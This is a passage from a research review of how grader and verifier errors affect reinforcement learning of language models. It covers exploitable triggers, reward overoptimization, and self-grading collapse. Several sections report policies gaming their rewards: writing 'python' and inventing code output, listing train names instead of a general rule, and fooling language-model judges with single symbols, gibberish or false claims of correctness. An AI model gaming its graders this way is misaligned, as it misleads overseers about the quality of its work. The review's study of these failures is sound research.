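Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or the response's content. Random error rates stay fixed during training, whereas systematic ones change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors. Gupta and Joshi count a systematic false positive as exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A mistake in an answer key, for example, is systematic but does not offer a trick that works on other problems.

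### Four outcomes on an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues' task is to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems at every step. They set the difficulty so that both models started with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. They then built one kind of error at a time into the grader and tested the trained models on 500 further problems:

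| Error built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
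| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The training curves fall into four categories: ideal, delayed, plateau and collapse. Ideal training has practically no grading errors. Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning. Accepting near-misses or the word "Certainly" produced a plateau, and accepting "python" produced a collapse, in which the true score eventually falls. These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

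The evidence that the delayed runs eventually catch up is weaker for OLMo. When the grader rejected half of OLMo's correct responses at random, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. It may have needed more time or had a lower ceiling.

False negatives did little lasting damage when the policy could find a way around them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every response in English, so the false-negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved, though after a longer delay. If the grader rejects every answer on a whole subject, the policy can't work around the errors, because it gets no useful signal about that subject.

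Some false positives are also hard to exploit even though they depend on the response. When the grader accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and learning was only delayed. In some runs the rate rose to about 50%, and scores tended to plateau. This happened mainly when the range was wide or close to the length responses settled at under the accurate grader.

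### Why accepting near-misses stops learning

The correct answer to the example above is 79.637, so a grader with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. Suppose four responses give 79.637, 79.6, 80.2 and −661.119. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The update discourages −661.119 but reinforces 79.6 and 80.2 as strongly as the exact answer.

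This helps at first, because the policy learns roughly how to do the sum. But as wildly wrong answers disappear, most of the remaining wrong answers are near-misses, which the grader accepts, so the false-positive rate rises towards 1. In the experiments it got there by about step 50. By then almost every group had four rewards of 1, which made the advantages in those groups zero and left little training signal to make the policy more exact.

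The grader's rule stayed the same throughout. It never rejected a correct answer, so Youden's J equaled 1 minus the false-positive rate. J fell almost to zero as the policy improved.

The plateau does not seem to come from an inability to do the arithmetic, at least for Qwen. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on near-misses solved 87.4%, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with an accurate grader. The model trained on near-misses could still produce exact answers, but training had stopped making them more common.

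Egashira and colleagues also halved the accepted range by allowing errors only above the correct answer, or only below it. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so its initial J was higher. Yet the final scores were lower, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided tolerance rewards systematic overestimates or underestimates.

The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, collapsed at most of the tolerances tested and plateaued only when the tolerance was reduced to 0.01%. The paper suggests that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

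### Which triggers cause a collapse?

"Certainly" and "python" are both easy words to write, but they led to very different scores because the reward reinforced a whole way of responding, not just the word. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, which hurt their arithmetic.

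To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

where A* is the advantage a response would receive from an accurate grader. If C(t) is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. Suppose one of four responses is correct, so the accurate advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.58. One that appears only in two wrong responses has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

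They tested this idea with about 60 three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. For each phrase, they trained a model with a grader that accepted any response containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
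| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread with correct answers and cause a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but faded if they were rare. The model rewarded for the phrase "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering.

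J could not have predicted these differences. About 16% of OLMo's answers were right at the start, so even if every response with one of these phrases had been wrong, each grader would have accepted at most about 15% of wrong responses. J was therefore at least 0.84 for all four graders. If the errors had been random, all four runs should have been only slightly slower than a run with an accurate grader.

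Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage fade even though the flawed grader rewards them every time. One plausible reason is that training can reinforce a behaviour only when the policy samples it. If correct answers are more common than the phrase, they can spread faster until nearly every response earns a reward, which leaves no signal to make the phrase more common.

The four examples do not fit Gupta and Joshi's description of the loss as following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. "To the result" has the largest product and "reason step by" the smallest, yet both ended below "let me verify", whose product lies between theirs. The two quantities are better treated as separate conditions. Even then, the evidence comes from one run per phrase on a single task, and a time limit stopped some runs before their planned 300 steps.

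How often the grader makes this error also matters. If it always accepts wrong responses containing "python", a policy that always writes the word earns as much as one that always answers correctly. If it accepts them only 80% of the time, answering correctly earns more. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's score first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was almost as fast as with an accurate grader.

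Researchers can estimate conditional advantage before training from a sample of the starting model's responses, but they need an accurate grader for the sample and must already suspect what the trigger is.

### Using an accurate grader for some of the steps

An accurate grader that is too expensive to use all the time might still be affordable for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between a flawed grader and the oracle. Using the oracle once every 10 steps was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, the score still collapsed, though slightly more slowly. Using the oracle every second step prevented the collapse.

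In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the flawed grader's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which both graders accepted. Once the flawed grader accepted everything, the steps it graded produced no updates, and the policy learned almost entirely from the steps the oracle graded, which is why learning looked delayed rather than stopped.

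### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse exploitable errors mathematically. They assume that the grader accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), where p is the share of responses that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the reward rises but the share of correct responses falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

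They find that two influences affect q. First, wrong responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so a larger q favours further growth. Second, q depends on how the policy generalises. A parameter change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour the accepted errors, perhaps more than the correct responses. It can also disfavour those errors, and if this effect is strong enough, q shrinks. Both influences change as the policy changes, so growth at one point in training does not guarantee growth later.

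Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect these errors from the training record alone. Two cases can have the same policy and grader even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The responses, rewards and updates follow the same distribution in both, so a monitor that sees only this record cannot tell them apart. The theorem does not rule out a monitor that can recognise a bad program or a false argument, because that monitor has extra information about correctness. Experiments on errors in real graders therefore need a second, more accurate way to judge correctness.

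### A logic checker that models learned to satisfy

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used such a second check on puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some travelling east and others west, and has to write a general rule for which ones go east, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The ordinary checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a general rule.

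The stricter checker renames the trains and their cars before testing the same response, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and recorded both scores in both runs. In the run trained with the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

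Only the checker differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the checker caused the model to learn the shortcut. But the size of the gap does not show how much the shortcut lowered the ceiling. That depends on how much higher the stricter score rose in the other run, and Helff and colleagues do not report this difference. They also have only one run with each checker.

Their tests of existing models suggest that models use the shortcut more often when a genuine solution is hard to find. GPT-5 nano listed names in none of the 250 easiest puzzles but in 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 across 1,000 puzzles at its highest. Olmo 3 32B used none, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13. These comparisons are less controlled than the training experiment, and the OpenAI models' training methods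 are not public.

Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments in which policies learned to exploit language-model judges or tamper with test harnesses they could edit. True performance often stalled or collapsed as a result.

### Leaky tests with little measured harm

A grader can have many persistent false positives without the policy learning to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The original benchmark has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding it with either the original tests or the extra ones, with five runs for each reward. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before collecting the results.

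The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 other problems, graded by the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval: 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower). This met Zhang's preregistered criterion for showing that any loss was below 1.5 points.

That margin is fairly wide compared with the gains from training. Both versions improved on their starting model by only about 2 points across these problems, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. The experiment shows that the inflated training reward was mostly a measurement error, but it doesn't rule out that accurate tests would make a difference in a run with much larger gains.

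The policy did not seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. False positives, counted here as programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also ran 800-step experiments on two other small models and found no growth in the share of false positives, although one of these experiments could easily have missed a moderate increase. The starting models already made the same kinds of mistakes. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not settled on one program that passed the tests.

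One shortcut works on every train puzzle, whereas the gaps in the MBPP tests vary from problem to problem, so there may be no general trick for the policy to learn. But the models and tasks also differ. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find gaps that they could not.

The false positives were quite predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems flagged by this check, 45.9% of the responses rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Because the extra tests can also be wrong, Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and confirmed only 47.6% as faulty.

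### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong answer key is more harmful than a test with gaps because it also rejects the correct answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues strongly on this basis against earlier claims that training tolerates bad rewards.

One result that Zhu and Kang question comes from Shao and colleagues, who found that rewarding particular wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by only 5 points less than rewarding correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers using language models, a symbolic maths checker and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be correct. Some of these were valid alternatives missing from the original key, and others were in an unexpected format.

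The same model was then trained on the remaining 12,769 problems until it stopped improving. On MATH-500, it scored 9.0 points below a model trained on correct answers. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another maths competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the starting model. Models trained with randomly chosen numbers as the answers ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model.

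Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier result mainly to the correct answers left in the data, but those answers may not fully explain it. In their experiments, the average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. At that rate, removing the 16.4% of answers that were correct would add about 1.5 points to the loss, but the two studies differ by 4 points on MATH-500. The loss could grow faster when almost all answers are wrong, but differences in training or evaluation could also have contributed.

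The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so it could match them easily. Its average training reward was 149% higher than when it trained on correct answers, and its responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", because training rewards the model for errors it was already likely to make.

They also criticise studies that reverse rewards at random, because an ordinary answer checker makes the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Random reversals can leave the average update on every problem pointing in the right direction. But if a problem's answer key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct response and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative for that problem however often the policy tries it.

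This may also explain why correcting for the overall error rate did not help. When half of the answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they supplied with the true error rates. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers. A correction based on the average error rate treats every problem alike, whether or not its answer key is wrong.

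Their final experiment used human errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set, and the forward correction again failed to close the gap consistently. Unlike most of the evidence on grading errors, this result covers large models and mistakes that weren't introduced on purpose.

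## Does a better grader raise the level that training reaches?

Zhu and Kang improved one part of a grader by correcting the answer key for database queries. Researchers have also varied the part that judges the response. The oldest systematic evidence comes from training on human preferences, which uses no answer key. As in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, a reward model learns from comparisons and the policy trains on its scores, but the comparisons are between pairs of written responses.

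### Reward models of different sizes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can push such a score before the true reward falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

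They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting one as d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. With the starting policy's average gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

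best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, but in both, α mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

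Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where the slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. The gold score peaks at 0.68, at a distance of 2.7, and falls back to zero at a distance of 7.4. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.20, the peak rises to 0.90 and moves to a distance of 4.5.

Larger proxies had this kind of effect. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The policy could therefore move further from its starting point and reach a higher gold score before the score started to decline. This is a higher peak, not a higher ceiling, because the fitted curve keeps falling with more optimisation, and getting the benefit depends on stopping the run in time.

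Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the shape. The first is that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores also selects for high noise. When the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, only three-quarters of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that the policy moves outside the range of responses the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

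More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The proxies were limited by the amount of preference data rather than by training time, since training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

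In these experiments, a KL penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, but did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher score, and it peaked at almost the same distance. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks exploited the reward in a way that smaller ones did not. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they doubt that either policy was capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively.

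### What later work added

The peak also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline after the peak.

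Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They show that the gain in true reward is at most roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

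The formula comes from a selection problem. The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can only help pick the best of that many. Moving further from the starting policy raises the limit until K reaches log(pM), and after that only more data can raise it. But with p at 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 41%.

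To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score from best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. These fits are good evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weak evidence for the exact formula, although tests on two larger proxies favour √(log M) over log M.

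They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, but real reward models generalise from one response to another. How well they generalise could matter more than the number of comparisons.

### Recovering correct answers that a rule rejects

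In training with verifiable rewards, the most common fix is to add a second grader that rechecks rejected answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to do this. TinyV checks a response only when a rule-based maths grader has rejected it, and it adds about 6% to the cost of training.

False negatives had kept the policy from learning from some of its correct responses. Early in a run, the rule marked every response wrong on about 50% of the problems, while two larger language models did so on only about 35%. On roughly 15% of the problems, then, the policy had produced a correct solution at least once but received no reward.

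Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 problems, with and without TinyV:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

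The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a test that Xu and colleagues assembled from problems whose answers are hard to grade. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the rule was known to reject correct answers, so this is close to a best case for TinyV. But they graded the three standard tests with the rule, which may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV.

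The scores rose faster with TinyV and were still higher at the end of training. This suggests a higher plateau, at least on answers in awkward formats, but training stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, so the other runs might have caught up if it had continued.

A much more accurate grader can bring an even smaller gain. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained graders with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on answers from 15 language models. The smallest judged 96.9% of answers correctly on the paper's test set, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a popular rule-based grader. But Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with rewards from xVerify scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with rewards from Math-Verify.

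Part of the explanation is that the test set includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. On the maths questions alone, Math-Verify's accuracy was 86.7%, against 94.6% for the smallest xVerify model. The policy can also adapt to the grader. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which removes some of its false negatives.

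### When a more accurate grader is easier to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, used the same setup to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with either a rule alone or a hybrid grader, in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rule rejects. The table gives each language model's precision and recall on a fixed set of rejected answers. Precision is the share of its accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The last two columns give the policy's best average score on six benchmarks, with a rule as the grader in the first and GPT-4o in the second.

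| Model that rechecks rejected answers | Precision | Recall | Policy's score (rule) | Policy's score (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to grade | 0.73 | 0.62 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| General-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.8 | 60.0 |

Adding a language model to the grader helped, but using a more accurate one did not help further. Although General-verifier was by far the best at rechecking answers, the policy trained with it scored about the same as the policy trained with the weakest model.

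The size of the gain also depends on which grader scores the final test. The first hybrid grader improved the policy by 3.2 points when the rule graded the test and by 2.0 when GPT-4o did. On one benchmark, Minerva, the order reversed under GPT-4o, and the policy trained on the rule alone scored higher. Gupta and Joshi, citing a later version of the paper, put the average gain at 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time.

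The table reports the best result from each run, so the fine-tuned grader's score of 58.1 does not reflect a collapse during its run. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the policy did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy fell.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick answer on each grader. Fine-tuning had made their own grader easier to fool with some of these. Answers that began by claiming, for example, to come from an AI assistant that knows the answer is correct fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning. In the main comparison, the tricks almost never worked on two xVerify models. Those models give a verdict directly, whereas the more vulnerable graders write out their reasoning first, which a misleading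 answer can disrupt. This difference may not explain the result, since the graders also differ in their training data.

A second experiment tested the effect of repairing errors of this type. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Li, Wu and Liu in which a policy trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on maths problems, mostly by producing empty answers. Training the judge further on inputs that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. The repaired judges still accepted 9% to 31% of wrong answers containing newly discovered tricks, so with longer training the policy might have learned another way to fool them.

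### Why accuracy on a fixed test predicts so little

Inaccurate judges seem to be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that Yan and colleagues found that judges at most 81% accurate pushed a policy below its starting score, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. There is no reason to expect the same thresholds elsewhere, but Plesner and colleagues also found that a strong judge trained a much better policy than a weak one.

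A judge's accuracy depends on how many answers are correct. If only 20% are, a judge that rejects everything has an accuracy of 80% but a Youden's J of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. If half are correct and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, an accuracy of 81% gives a J of 0.62. Purely random errors at that rate should slow learning but not reverse it.

J can also overstate a grader's usefulness, because GRPO compares only responses to the same problem. Suppose a policy gets half of the problems right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. A grader that accepts every answer to the easier problems and rejects every answer to the harder ones has an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.8. But the policy would learn nothing from it, because all responses to the same problem would receive the same reward. A less accurate grader would be more useful if it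 could distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

A fixed test also cannot include responses the policy has not yet learned to write. Before training, hardly any answers consist of a single brace, so accepting them barely affects a grader's accuracy, but after 450 steps such answers can determine the outcome of training. Training can also make a grader's weaknesses matter less, for example when policies learn to use the answer box.

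Even on ordinary test sets, the same family of graders can have different accuracy. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology, with answers from a reasoning model. A 9-billion-parameter xVerify model judged 89.1% of these answers correctly, whereas xVerify models of that size had scored above 96% on their developers' own tests.

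Finally, a better grader cannot help much if something else, such as exploration, limits the policy.

Accuracy has been more informative when the graders are similar. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of model size and amount of training data. These reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they probably had similar weaknesses. In simulated robot tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to better policies. Accuracy seems least reliable for choosing between different kinds of grader, such as a rule and a language model, and engineers often face that choice.

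### Better judges and badly written rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so some training recipes reward a response according to a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge checks one by one. A medical rubric might give points for naming a likely diagnosis and for saying when to seek urgent care. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet. The rubric may also omit something important, such as a penalty for false statements, and then even a perfect judge would reward the wrong response.

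Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) studied both problems, and Gupta and Joshi summarise the results. Measured against a panel of leading models, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, so its J was 0.83. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, for a J of 0.76. During medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that the weak judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, even though these error rates look fairly low.

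There was no such trend with a strong judge, so using one fixed the first problem. But when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had apparently made the policy better at meeting the rubric's criteria but worse overall. The other judges' own preferences may explain part of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the rubric is also at fault.

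Changing the rubric can matter as much as changing the judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while policies trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. In a third study, leaving criteria out of a rubric lowered scores gradually, while reversing the criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9.

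A stronger judge can also make exploitation harder to detect. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that do not. Policies learned to exploit the non-reasoning judges at every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but they had learned to fool that judge too. They also reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Any experiment that uses one model to check another, including the original one by Gao and colleagues, carries this risk.

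### Rewards from the model's own answers

The easiest grader to obtain is the policy itself, because it needs no answer key. Majority-vote training has the policy answer a problem several times and treats the most common answer as correct. Other methods reward the policy for being confident.

Such rewards can be more accurate than the labels they are based on. Suppose the right answer is 40, and eight responses give 12, 12, 7, 9, 15, 31, 52 and 60. The majority answer, 12, is wrong, but six of the eight responses still correctly receive no reward. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, while 92% of the rewards were. The 92% figure is somewhat misleading, though, because rewards can be mostly accurate and still reinforce only a wrong answer, as they do with 12 in this example.

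Training with majority voting as the grader mostly makes the policy's most common answer more common. This raises the score on problems where that answer is right and lowers it on the others. In one study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. If training only made the policy give its initial majority answer every time, accuracy could not exceed about 74% on MATH-500 and 27% on AIME 2024, however long the run. The policy could do better only if training on some problems changed its most common answer on others.

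The method can work very well on small sets of problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although the model may have seen some of those problems before. He et al. (2026) tested several rewards that came from the model itself on a full-sized training set. All of them eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

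An average score can hide the early damage. In another study, pass@1 held steady or rose during majority-vote training across three models, yet the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Several groups have found ways to delay the collapse without outside information, but these methods cannot correct a majority answer that is consistently wrong.

A small amount of outside checking can raise the level that training reaches. One method accepts the majority answer only if the program Lean can verify a formal proof of it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this worked about as well as training on true answers. One model scored 35.40 with this method and 35.56 with true answers. Even a poor check can be useful. In another experiment, only 25% to 39% of the answers a software tool approved were correct, but giving those answers extra weight in the vote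 beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

Correct labels for just 20% of the problems also prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but the policy still collapsed when they picked the same number at random. Egashira and colleagues found that the benefit of mixing in an oracle depended on how often they used it. For a policy that grades itself, it also matters which problems the outside check covers.

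## How can one test whether a noisy grader sets the plateau?

A measured plateau depends on both the policy's accuracy and the grader's mistakes, so a test has to start by separating the two. Let a be the share of responses that are correct and m the share that the grader accepts. The grader accepts 1 − FNR of the correct responses and FPR of the wrong ones, so

m = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + J × a

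Solving for the true accuracy gives

a = (m − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Wang, Liu and Li applied the same formula to individual rewards in Atari games.

Suppose a run levels off at a measured pass rate of 0.72, and an audit finds an FPR of 0.02 and an FNR of 0.10. Then J is 0.88, and the true accuracy is 0.70 / 0.88 = 0.80. If the policy later learns to produce more false positives and the FPR rises to 0.30, J falls to 0.60. If the measured pass rate is still 0.72, the true accuracy has fallen ten points, to 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

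True accuracy can also rise while measured accuracy stays flat. If the FPR had stayed at 0.02 and the policy had adopted a format that the grader often rejects, raising the FNR to 0.20, a measured accuracy of 0.72 would mean a true accuracy of 0.90.

Constant error rates distort the curve too. With a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.10, measured scores can only range from 0.30 to 0.90, and a true gain of ten points is measured as six. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a grader overstates accuracy when the true value is below 0.75 and understates it when the true value is above 0.75.

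### How precise is the corrected score?

The error rates have to come from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses with trusted labels as well as the grader's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected score:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/w + a² × FNR(1 − FNR)/c] / J²

Here n is the number of graded responses, and w and c are the numbers of wrong and correct responses in the calibration set. Grading more responses reduces only the first term. Because the formula divides by J², a weak grader needs far more labels for the same precision.

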